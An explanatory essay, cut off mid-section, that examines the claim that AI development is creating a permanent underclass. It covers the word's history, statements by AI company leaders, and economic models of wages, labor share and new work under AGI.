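# Is AI Development Deliberately Creating a Permanent Underclass? The Arguments and the Evidence

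## What the claim says and where it came from

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the "permanent underclass" means people whose work has lost its economic value because machines can do it, and who can no longer earn or save their way out. Economic value here means what others would pay for the work, not anyone's moral worth. The phrase spread online in 2025 and 2026, mostly among people in or near the AI industry in San Francisco. People who use it usually give a deadline for avoiding this outcome.

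Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, first published in The New York Times, describes the theory that people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labor. After that, everyone would stay in their current class. The rich would put superintelligent machines to work, and the rest would live on welfare because nobody would have a reason to hire them. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder who dropped out of Stanford, summed up his peers' mood for Sun by calling this year a human's "last chance to be a part of the innovation."

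The argument is that people who own nothing can now use their wages to save for a deposit, get a degree or start a small business, but would lose those routes if companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. Their wages would stop, and what they already owned would determine most of what they had afterwards. A widely read forum essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, makes a more careful version of the argument. It argues that labor-replacing AI gives society less reason to care about people and entrenches whoever already holds power. The author later added a note complaining that readers had taken "capital" to mean only money, when it also covers factories and data centers, and had taken the main worry to be inequality between people. The author's worry was broader and included whether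 social change would remain possible at all.

Sun interviewed more than fifty researchers, economists and policy experts for the essay, as she recounts in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026), and found a bleak consensus inside the industry about what AI will do to workers. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* also reports that insiders at the top AI companies almost unanimously expect mass job loss. But Sun reports that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass, and that her industry sources were gloomier in private than when she was recording. These accounts are decent evidence of what insiders think, but much weaker evidence about labor markets, because insiders are not experts on them.

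### The word before AI

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal is usually credited with the term "underclass." In the early 1960s, he used it for the unemployed, the underemployed and the "unemployables" in the United States, people whom economic change was cutting off from the life of the nation. Sun also traces the word to the 1960s, when it referred to factory workers left behind by the postwar automation boom. In this usage, the cause was economic and did not depend on how poor people behaved.

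The sociologist William Julius Wilson kept to that sense in *The Declining Significance of Race* (1978), which argued that a history of discrimination had created a black underclass and that later economic and technological changes had made its position permanent. The idea that technology makes an underclass permanent therefore dates back to at least 1978.

Other writers in the 1980s defined the underclass by conduct rather than jobs. The journalist Ken Auletta sorted it into long-term welfare recipients, street criminals, hustlers, and drunks and drifters. The political scientist Lawrence Mead, in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986), defined it as poor people who also behaved badly. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026) recalls that the group once drew wide attention, from scholarly quarterlies to acts of Congress, and describes its members as people who lived on welfare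 though they could work. The sociologist Herbert Gans objected in 1990 that Americans had come to use Myrdal's economic term for mostly black and Hispanic people whom they thought undeserving because of their behavior. Gans called the term a racial code word. Wilson acknowledged the criticism and switched to "ghetto poor."

City Journal says it is probably a coincidence that Silicon Valley picked the same word. That may be right, but today's usage is much closer to Myrdal's than to Mead's, because people who use the word now blame the loss of work on machines, not on the habits of those who lose it. The new usage may be closest to that of the Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who described the underclass as oppressed but not consistently exploited. Employers exploit workers because they need their labor, which also gives workers the power to stop production. Nobody above Wright's underclass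 wants its labor, so its only power is to disrupt, for instance through crime. The AI version extends the condition Wright saw in poor city districts to most of the population.

### What technology leaders have said

Much of the argument over the phrase comes from confusing forecasts, warnings and accusations. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a number and a date. A warning is a claim about what will happen unless people act to prevent it. An accusation is a claim that somebody wants the outcome or knowingly accepts it.

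Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, traces how his position changed. In May 2025 Amodei gave the news site Axios a hedged forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

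The word "underclass" appeared in January 2026 in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which gives four reasons to doubt that workers will recover from AI as they did from earlier machines. Three are that AI improves fast, that it covers a very wide range of mental work, and that its makers quickly train away the weaknesses users find. The fourth, which leads to the underclass, is that AI matches people of lower ability first and then those of higher ability. Anthropic's coding models went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and Amodei sees the same progression starting in white-collar work generally. Earlier machines displaced people with a particular skill, who could learn another, but AI may displace people of "lower intellectual ability," which retraining does not change. Amodei writes that he does not know where these people would go, and that he is "concerned that they could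 form an unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass.'"

Amodei's passage differs from the online theory in two ways. It does not contain the word "permanent", and it divides people by ability rather than ownership. A gifted programmer with no savings would be safe for a while on Amodei's account but doomed on the online one, and the reverse is true of an heir with little ability. This second difference shrinks over time, because Amodei also expects AI to be able to do everything eventually, at which point ability would no longer protect anyone.

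By May 2026 Amodei sounded milder. He said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which grows to fill their day and makes them about ten times as productive. In January he had described this same pattern in the history of farming, but said he would bet against AI following it. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and enduring job loss whatever anyone does, and that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology." He called this undesirable and dangerous, and said he was raising it so that governments and companies could prepare. A policy framework Anthropic released with the essay covers outcomes ranging from modest growth to a doubling of output while wages collapse. Together, these statements are a warning without a precise probability. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head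 of economics, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year.

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021), the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero once powerful enough AI joined the workforce, and that "even more power will shift from labor to capital." He did not make either prediction conditional on government policy, but he said that most people would end up worse off than they were in 2021 if policy did not adapt. He expected new jobs to appear, as they had after every technological revolution, but thought many of them would create little economic value as people now measure it, so he wanted citizens to own a share of companies and land. At a seminar the following year, recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman said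 that predictions of a world without jobs had always been wrong. He also told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously, but said his economic ones were "probably bad."

In his later remarks, Altman is still worried but somewhat less confident about remedies. In *Three Observations*, from 2025, he wrote that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up." On March 11, 2026, at an investment conference in Washington, he said that capitalism had depended on some balance between the two, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU," the kind of chip that runs AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, quotes him as adding, "I don't think anyone knows what to do." According to the same article, Altman had called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer" a few months before.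 Since then he has emphasized his view that AI will not end work. In a post covered in Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he said the company aims to "augment and elevate" people, and in June Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want."

Sun asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs its research institute, whether he expected AI to create a permanent underclass. "This is basically a societal choice," Clark answered. He thinks the default path, in which society lets the technology advance unchecked and considers the effects later, is dire. He also thinks a richer society could choose to employ many more teachers and nurses and pay them far better. Sun agrees that an underclass would be a policy choice, but points out that AI companies' core business relies on the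 disruption they warn about.

These statements changed as others repeated them. On June 3, 2026, the US senator Elizabeth Warren posted that "tech execs are saying AI will create a 'permanent underclass,'" and Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* found that hers drew the most engagement of any post making that claim. Warren had turned a warning into a forecast. Amodei wrote "could," Altman was talking about bargaining power, and Clark declined to predict anything. Others go further and accuse the companies. The journalist Karen Hao, quoted at length in Picciano's *Karen Hao*, calls the leading AI companies "modern-day empires" that will soon be able to reshape most of society as they please.

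Some leaders reject the forecast outright. George (2026), in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls the "permanent underclass" panic the lump-of-labor fallacy "with updated branding." The fallacy is to assume that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work machines do is lost to people. George accepts that AI will eliminate some roles but denies that it will cause permanent unemployment across the whole economy, because human wants keep growing and new work grows with them. Fortune (2023) reported the same argument from Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder. The objection works against anyone who thinks the number of jobs is fixed. Amodei agrees that it isn't but argues that AI will be good at the new jobs too, so the disagreement is over whether people or AI would do the new work.

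### Wages, shares, and poor versus unequal

Testing any of this requires the standard economic account of wages, which starts from what one more worker adds. Say a bakery has four bakers, and a fifth would add bread worth $180 a day after the cost of ingredients. The owner gains by hiring at any wage below $180, and competition between bakeries pushes pay up toward that figure. If a better oven raises the value the fifth baker adds to $300, the most the owner would pay goes up. If a machine can do the baker's entire job for $20 a day, the most the owner would pay drops to $20, since the owner can always rent another machine. People call both of these automation, but the wage rises when the equipment helps the baker and falls when it replaces the baker.

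The labor share is the fraction of national income that pays for work. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, factories and the other things besides labor that go into production. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek put the labor share at about two-thirds of all output and said that AI could shrink it significantly if it succeeds as a substitute for labor.

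Suppose the bakery as a whole earns $900 a day after ingredients, and new machines then triple that to $2,700. Very different things can happen to the bakers:

| | All wages | Owner's income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | $600 | $300 | 67% |
| Machines mostly help the bakers | $750 | $1,950 | 28% |
| Machines mostly replace the bakers | $100 | $2,600 | 4% |

In the middle row, the labor share has collapsed and the bakers are further behind the owner, but they are a quarter better off than before. Only in the bottom row are they both further behind the owner and poorer. A falling labor share therefore does not show that workers are getting poorer, though a lot of writing about AI treats it as if it did.

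The same caution applies to wealth. AEI's *What liberals get wrong about the middle class* reports that the wealthiest group of American families, 3 percent of the total in 2022, held 53 percent of all wealth that year, up from 26 percent earlier. It still concludes that the middle class has not been hollowed out, and says that whether inequality has risen is a separate question. Prices also matter, because poverty depends on what an income buys. Altman expects AI to make most goods far cheaper, which would let a low wage buy more, but he also thinks land, which everyone needs for housing, may become much more expensive.

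In this debate, an underclass must be poor, or at least dependent, and cut off from the usual ways of moving up. A very large gap between the top and bottom of a rich society does not by itself create an underclass.

### The six premises

The strongest form of the claim is that AI development is deliberately creating a permanent underclass while wealth and power become concentrated among a few people. This claim is right only if six things are true.

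1. Work loses value. AI does so much of what people do, so cheaply, that a large part of the population can no longer earn a living.
2. Income passes to owners. Money that once paid wages goes to the people who own machines, data centers, land and shares.
3. A few companies keep the gains. The profits stay with a handful of AI firms and their investors, and competition does not spread them across the economy.
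4. The division is permanent. People without capital, and their children, have no way to cross over.
5. Politics does not correct it. Governments fail to tax, redistribute or regulate enough to change the result.
6. The outcome is deliberate. Somebody with the power to bring it about intends it.

Each of these can be true when the ones before and after it are false. In the middle row of the bakery table, income shifts to the owner while the bakers' work gains value. Work could also lose value without enriching a few companies. Altman himself compares AI to the transistor, which ended up in nearly everything and whose gains spread very widely, though few people thought about transistor companies. If many firms sell equally good AI, translators might lose their living while those firms earn thin profits, and most of the benefit would go to people who need something translated.

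The claim that the underclass would be permanent also needs its own argument. Amodei says explicitly that speed alone does not stop labor markets from recovering and only makes the transition unusually painful. The investment firm Khosla Ventures accepts nearly all of the first premise in a published forecast, but predicts no underclass. It expects work to become optional and redistribution to give everyone a minimum standard of living well above today's. Anyone who finds that forecast naive is disputing its politics, and could still agree with everything it says about the technology.

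So evidence for one premise may not support the others. A fall in hiring for entry-level jobs is evidence about the value of work. An AI company's enormous stock market valuation is evidence about who investors expect to keep the gains, but not about whether a laid-off paralegal will find other work. A leaked memo in which an executive looked forward to an underclass would support the charge of intent, but it wouldn't show that an underclass will form.

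The premises affect one another. People who lose their jobs also lose economic leverage, the bargaining power they have because employers need their work and governments need their taxes, and may then find it harder to make politicians act. But the full claim is still demanding because it requires all six premises to be true. Someone who gave each a 70 percent chance and treated them as unrelated should give the full claim about a 12 percent chance. Links between the premises would raise that figure, but not to near certainty.

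Without the last premise, the claim is weaker but still serious. The first five premises describe an underclass that nobody planned, which is also how Myrdal's came about. Sun thinks Silicon Valley could produce one through market logic alone, because any company that believes human-replacing AI is inevitable has a strong incentive to build it first. Amodei makes a similar point in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls his bleakest, where he says AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very hard to restrain. People who cannot find paid work will struggle to pay rent whether or not anyone intended it. But intent affects the remedy, since replacing the people in charge would do little about an outcome that competition produces by itself.

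## Whether AI could make human work worth little or nothing

The first of the six premises is that work loses its value. People who argue about this often have different outcomes in mind. Wages could fall to zero, meaning nobody would pay anything for human work. They could stay above zero but fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive. Or they could stay decent, and even rise, while output grows so much faster that total wages become a tiny share of the economy.

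Only the first two would leave people unable to earn a living. The third is like the middle row of the bakery table, and the clearest economic model of AGI predicts this outcome.

### Restrepo's model of work and compute

The model comes from the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, begins with a list of every kind of work that produces something of value. People can do each task, and so can computers if they have enough compute. The total amount of a task that gets done is:

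amount done = human work + (compute used ÷ α)

Here α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work at that task. If α for an hour of bookkeeping is 5 units, then 50 units of compute add as much bookkeeping as ten more hours of a bookkeeper's work. α is infinite for a task that computers cannot do.

Restrepo makes two assumptions. The first is that AGI arrives, which he defines as α becoming finite for every task. Compute could then do any task, though using it might not always be worthwhile. The second is that the total amount of compute, though limited at any moment, grows without limit over time. For physical tasks, he counts energy as part of compute and assumes that computers can control whatever machines the task needs. He includes work that seems to depend on a human touch, such as therapy, because he thinks enough compute would make up for whatever an AI therapist lacked,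 though the amount needed might be enormous.

He then divides tasks into bottlenecks and supplementary tasks. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, delivery, science and national security. A task is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that task stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

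Restrepo's first result is that compute ends up doing at least part of every bottleneck task. Suppose delivery is a bottleneck and only people do it. The number of people limits deliveries while growing compute expands everything else, so an additional delivery keeps getting more valuable. The value of a unit of compute in its other uses does not keep rising like this, so eventually compute would produce more value in delivery, and firms will move it there. The value of a supplementary task never has to rise that far, so people may keep some of those tasks to themselves permanently.

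People can go on doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, but their work now combines with compute in a different way. Before AGI the two multiply each other: better computers make an accountant more productive, as the better oven did for the baker. Once compute does every bottleneck task, the two only add up. A worker who does a task frees the compute that would otherwise have done it, and that compute goes off to produce something else. Each worker is therefore worth a certain number of units of compute. If every task is a bottleneck, total output becomes:

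output = A × (all compute + the compute equivalent of all workers)

A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Supplementary work that only people do adds a further amount, which has an upper limit. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which workers earn what they add to output, so the wage follows directly:

wage = A × the compute needed to replace the worker

He measures the compute needed to replace a worker at whichever of their possible tasks needs the most, because that is where the worker saves the most. People who do supplementary work that no machine does earn less than the formula gives. If their wages rose above that amount, firms would use compute to replace them. Work that AI leaves alone can therefore be secure, but its pay can't rise endlessly.

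*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) turned this into a forecast that most work will stay human. But Restrepo calls that only an "intriguing possibility" and does not estimate how much of today's work is supplementary.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, one unit of compute can replace one worker and produces $50,000 of output a year.

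| | Units of compute | Compute to replace one worker | Wage | Total output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early on | 100 | 1 unit | $50,000 | $10 million | 50% |
| After compute grows | 9,900 | 1 unit | $50,000 | $500 million | 1% |
| After AI also gets better at these workers' tasks | 9,900 | half a unit | $25,000 | $497.5 million | 0.5% |

Between the first row and the second, the workers' combined pay stays at $5 million, while the compute owners' income rises from $5 million to $495 million. With still more compute, the labor share would keep falling toward zero, but the wage would remain $50,000.

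In the bottom row, better software halves the compute it takes to replace each worker, and the wage halves with it. This assumes that a unit of compute still produces $50,000, which is reasonable if the improvement affects only what these workers do. If software improved equally at every task in the economy, each unit of compute would also produce twice as much, A would double, and the wage would stay at $50,000. So the workers most at risk in this model are those doing tasks where AI's compute requirements fall faster than they do elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That estimate is based on benchmarks in math, science and games of skill, which resemble an analyst's work much more than a plumber's.

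Restrepo also gives figures that suggest how small the labor share might become. One human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, all the world's computers perform about 10²¹, and the long-run ceiling for computing might be 10⁵⁴. (Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ for all human brains combined, but that is the high estimate for a single brain.) Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations per second as today's computers. On this crude measure, compute would have to double about 16 times before labor's share fell to half, and each doubling after that would bring it closer to zero. If AI can do a job with less computing than a brain uses, labor's share would fall to half sooner.

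Wages would rise in Restrepo's extension of the model, in which AI also does scientific research. Technology would then keep improving, raising what every worker and every unit of compute produces. If compute grew by 10 percent a year and technology by 5 percent, output would grow by about 15 percent and wages by about 5 percent, but the labor share would still shrink toward zero.

In the years before the economy reaches this state, particular workers could do much worse. Restrepo contrasts two paths. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when that becomes cheap enough, so wages change smoothly and workers move gradually to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but know-how is scarce, firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. Pay can then jump for people whose skills are the last bottleneck in production, and it drops suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks.

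### The comparative advantage objection

Many economists answer fears about machine labor with comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive party can still gain by specializing in what it does least badly. Suppose an AI can produce 10 designs or 20 meals in an hour, and a person can produce 1 design or 10 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a design for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. Total output is higher if the person cooks and the AI designs, so the person keeps a job.

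Restrepo accepts the arithmetic but argues that humans and AI would not stay in their specialties. As compute grows, AI produces more designs, while the number of meals stays limited to what human cooks can make. If meals are a bottleneck, AI eventually starts cooking too. In the textbook example from David Ricardo, the economist behind the principle, only one of the two trading countries has to specialize fully. When one country is far larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. The human cook then earns what it would cost to have AI make the same ten meals, which is half an hour of AI time.

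So people would still have work, but it might pay very little. If an hour of AI time rents for $100, the cook earns $50 an hour. If the rent falls to $1, the cook earns 50 cents. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this point against comparative advantage generally. The principle shows that people do better by trading than by not trading, but it sets no minimum on what they earn. They could be employed and still not earn enough to buy the food they need to live. Barnett is right, so comparative advantage alone cannot guarantee anyone a living.

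The cook may not be poor, however. If AI time is that cheap, so is cooking, and 50 cents still pays someone to cook ten meals. But it may not cover the ingredients or housing. Whether cheap AI makes workers poor therefore depends on the price of things that AI cannot easily make more of.

### Scarce land and energy

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. Competitive markets already maximize output, so the move cannot raise the total. These workers must therefore add at least as much outside the zone as they would make inside it, so total wages must be at least as high as before AGI.

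Restrepo acknowledges that this argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need farmland, metals and power, and would have to outbid the owners of AI for them. The economists Benzell and Fradkin criticize the argument in an episode of their podcast, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Seth Benzell compares it to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest, take some wood and make a knife, and replies that a powerful AI might use up the wood first. He also suspects that investors would stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because the money would earn more in AI. Restrepo's fallback claim is that wages and returns to land combined would still rise. But that would do little for people who own no land, and the underclass claim is mostly about people who own very little.

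Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a set of comments on Restrepo's paper, also object to its starting point, because Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute at all. They doubt that workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation, and cite research showing that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt his assumption that output doubles whenever labor and compute both double, since materials such as rare earth minerals could still limit growth. And if the owners of AI gained enough political power, workers might no longer earn the value of what they add to output.

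Barnett's own forecast starts from these scarce resources. He uses a standard formula for output:

output = technology × laborᵃ × capitalᵇ × landᶜ

The exponents add up to 1. AGI that can do any job amounts to an enormous increase in labor. In the short run, copies of an AI may multiply much faster than factories, roads and railways, which leaves each worker, human or AI, with less to work with. If the exponent on labor is 0.6, for example, a tenfold increase in labor with everything else unchanged cuts the wage by about 60 percent.

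Barnett thinks new technology could outweigh this for many years, because AI would also speed up research and construction. In the long run, however, investment can multiply labor and capital but not land. If the exponents are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and labor and capital both grow about a thousandfold, output grows only about 500-fold and the wage halves. Better technology can make up the difference as long as it keeps improving, but Barnett argues that the improvement must eventually stop. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

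Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay for long below what people needed to eat, because some workers would starve, labor would become scarcer, and pay would recover. AGI would remove that limit, because owners could keep adding AI workers as long as each one's output covered the cost of its energy, which might be less than the cost of feeding a person. Energy and land that could be used to grow food would go to computers instead, and human wages might no longer buy enough food to live on.

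Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. His argument about physical limits does little to support the 20-year estimate, since he also says that technology is still far from those limits. A wage crash that soon would have to come from AI multiplying faster than factories and infrastructure, and Barnett calls that version of the argument imprecise and potentially misleading. Benzell and Andrey Fradkin are much more optimistic. Benzell gives a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today, and Fradkin about 80 percent. Even so, Benzell is more than 90 percent confident that labor's share of income will fall a long way, perhaps to between 5 and 20 percent, though he gives less than a 10 percent chance that it will drop below 1 percent in that time.

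Barnett says he is forecasting wages, not welfare. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) later wrote *Life after work* for their company Mechanize, which wants to automate all work as soon as possible. They expect wages to collapse while most people become vastly better off, because people would live on investments, property and government payments. This is possible, but it depends on who owns the machines and what governments do, neither of which follows from the wage model.

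### Horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines made worthless. The economist Wassily Leontief drew the comparison in the early 1980s. Horses had plenty of work pulling plows and wagons for the first century of the Industrial Revolution, then lost nearly all of it within a few decades of cheap engines arriving. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. Restrepo's formula also implies that a horse's work, valued at the engine power it saved, was worth less than the cost of keeping the horse, so comparative advantage did not protect horses' jobs.

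Workers differ from horses in other ways too. Horses could do only a few jobs, whereas people moved from farms to factories to offices as machines took over each kind of work. That difference would matter less after AGI, which by definition could do the next job too. A more lasting difference is that horses owned nothing and had no vote. An owner could stop feeding a horse he no longer needed, but a person who loses a wage may still have a house, a pension or a claim on the government. People are also customers, and some will pay extra for service from another person. The fate of horses is therefore good evidence that a worker's market value can fall below the cost of keeping that worker alive, but poor evidence about how people would live if that happened to them.

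### If physical work stays hard to automate

Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually do every kind of work, including physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) questions this assumption. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, often take computers far more processing than things people find hard, such as mathematics. Bara supposes that machines can never do some essential physical tasks, however much compute there is. People then keep doing those tasks, and labor's share of income settles at a level that depends on how much physical work matters to production. If physical and mental work each account for half of output, people keep half of all income. Their pay then rises as the economy grows, which never happens in Restrepo's basic model once AI can do everything.

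Bara's result holds only if physical work stays impossible to automate or compute stops growing. Restrepo's model lets some tasks need far more compute than others, and a very high compute requirement only postpones automation. In Bara's own numerical example, a physical task takes 10 million times as much compute to automate as a mental one, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. AI takes over the mental work after 11.5 years, and labor's share of income falls to a half. After 92 years it takes over the physical work too, and the share falls to zero. The dates mean little, because Bara sets the whole world's AI compute against only half a million workers. But it is quite plausible that there will be a long period in which office work loses its value while the work of builders and nurses keeps its value.

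Even where AI can do a task, it may cost too much. Thompson and colleagues point out that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI reports is much faster, but it is a fall in the cost of performance on benchmarks. A firm replacing a worker also has to pay for equipment, installation and checking.

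### How close current systems are

To track AI progress, the nonprofit METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI models on them. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In METR's original chart, the time horizons of leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

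A two-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. The human completion times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of an experienced team member. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs.

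The exact time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be about 4 or 23 hours instead. This hardly matters for the forecast, because if horizons double every four months, an error of that size would shift the forecast by about five months.

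A more important doubt is whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work. Newsroom America describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and math but much harder when nobody can tell for months whether a decision was good. In Restrepo's terms, α is already finite, and often low, for a wide range of software work, but it may still be very high for work that depends on judgment.

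AI may also be shortening the wait by speeding up AI research. METR studied this inside Anthropic and found, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that capabilities there are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

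Robots are much further from the premise. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports a record number of industrial robots in use, but a widening gap between these practical machines and the humanoids that get the headlines. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, on jobs such as folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, against 9 percent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behavior. This is fast progress, but few households would accept a robot that fails to finish nearly half the time. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more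 than four times as many as a year earlier. Most humanoids today are used for research, for display or in early factory and warehouse roles.

The labor share also depends on how much AI there is to do the work. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. An agent running day and night works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so the frontier agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people. The world has more than three billion workers, so people would still supply most of the working hours even if those frontier agents could do any job as well as a person, which they can't.

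## Whether new kinds of work would replace the old

Machines have taken over most of the work people did two centuries ago, yet most adults still have jobs. Optimists expect AI to follow the same pattern. They argue that automation makes goods cheaper, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things, and that employers then hire people to produce them.

Suppose a family earns $1,000 a month and spends $400 of it on food. If machines halve the price of food and the family eats as much as before, it has another $200 a month to spend on things it used to go without, such as restaurant meals or piano lessons. Farms then need fewer workers, but restaurants need more cooks.

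New kinds of work replaced most farm work in the United States. In 1810, 81 percent of the US population worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1 percent did, according to *AI and the Human Condition*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Food became cheaper and more plentiful, and the workers moved to factories and then to offices.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, explains why spending moved by citing a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri. They estimated that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. As people get richer, the mix of things they buy changes. They can eat only so much, but they can keep spending more on better restaurants and more attentive doctors.

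This is good evidence that people find new things to buy, but weaker evidence that those things will always need workers, because until now no machine could do most of the new jobs.

### New job titles since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of today's work is new. US Census Bureau staff use an index of about 35,000 job titles to classify what people write on their census forms. Staff add a title when it appears often enough and differs enough from existing ones. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. By comparing successive editions, Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had jobs whose titles had been added since 1940.

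The figure is approximate because the bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. The economists assumed that if 30 percent of the titles in an occupation are new, 30 percent of its workers hold them. A new title also doesn't always mean a new job. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but people had been choosing wine for diners long before. Imas's claim that six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940 is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

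Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since 1980, new work has mostly been in well-paid professions and, secondarily, in low-paid services. Among people who did not go to college, new work in low-paid personal and health services made up for most of the decline in new middle-skill work.

Autor and colleagues also asked which inventions lead to new work. They compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do, such as sorting mail, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, such as solar power. New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. The damage from automation also seems to have grown since 1980 while the gains from augmentation have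 not, though the economists warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

So automation did not create new work in the occupations where it destroyed the old. The new work came from other inventions and growing demand. Anyone forecasting AI's effect on work therefore has to estimate how much AI will help people make something new and how much it will do their present tasks.

### What happened to the telephone operators

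Averages over eighty years can hide what happens to the people whose jobs disappear. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) follows one such group, the telephone operators who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T, the country's largest employer, replaced most local operators in more than half of the national network with equipment that let callers dial for themselves.

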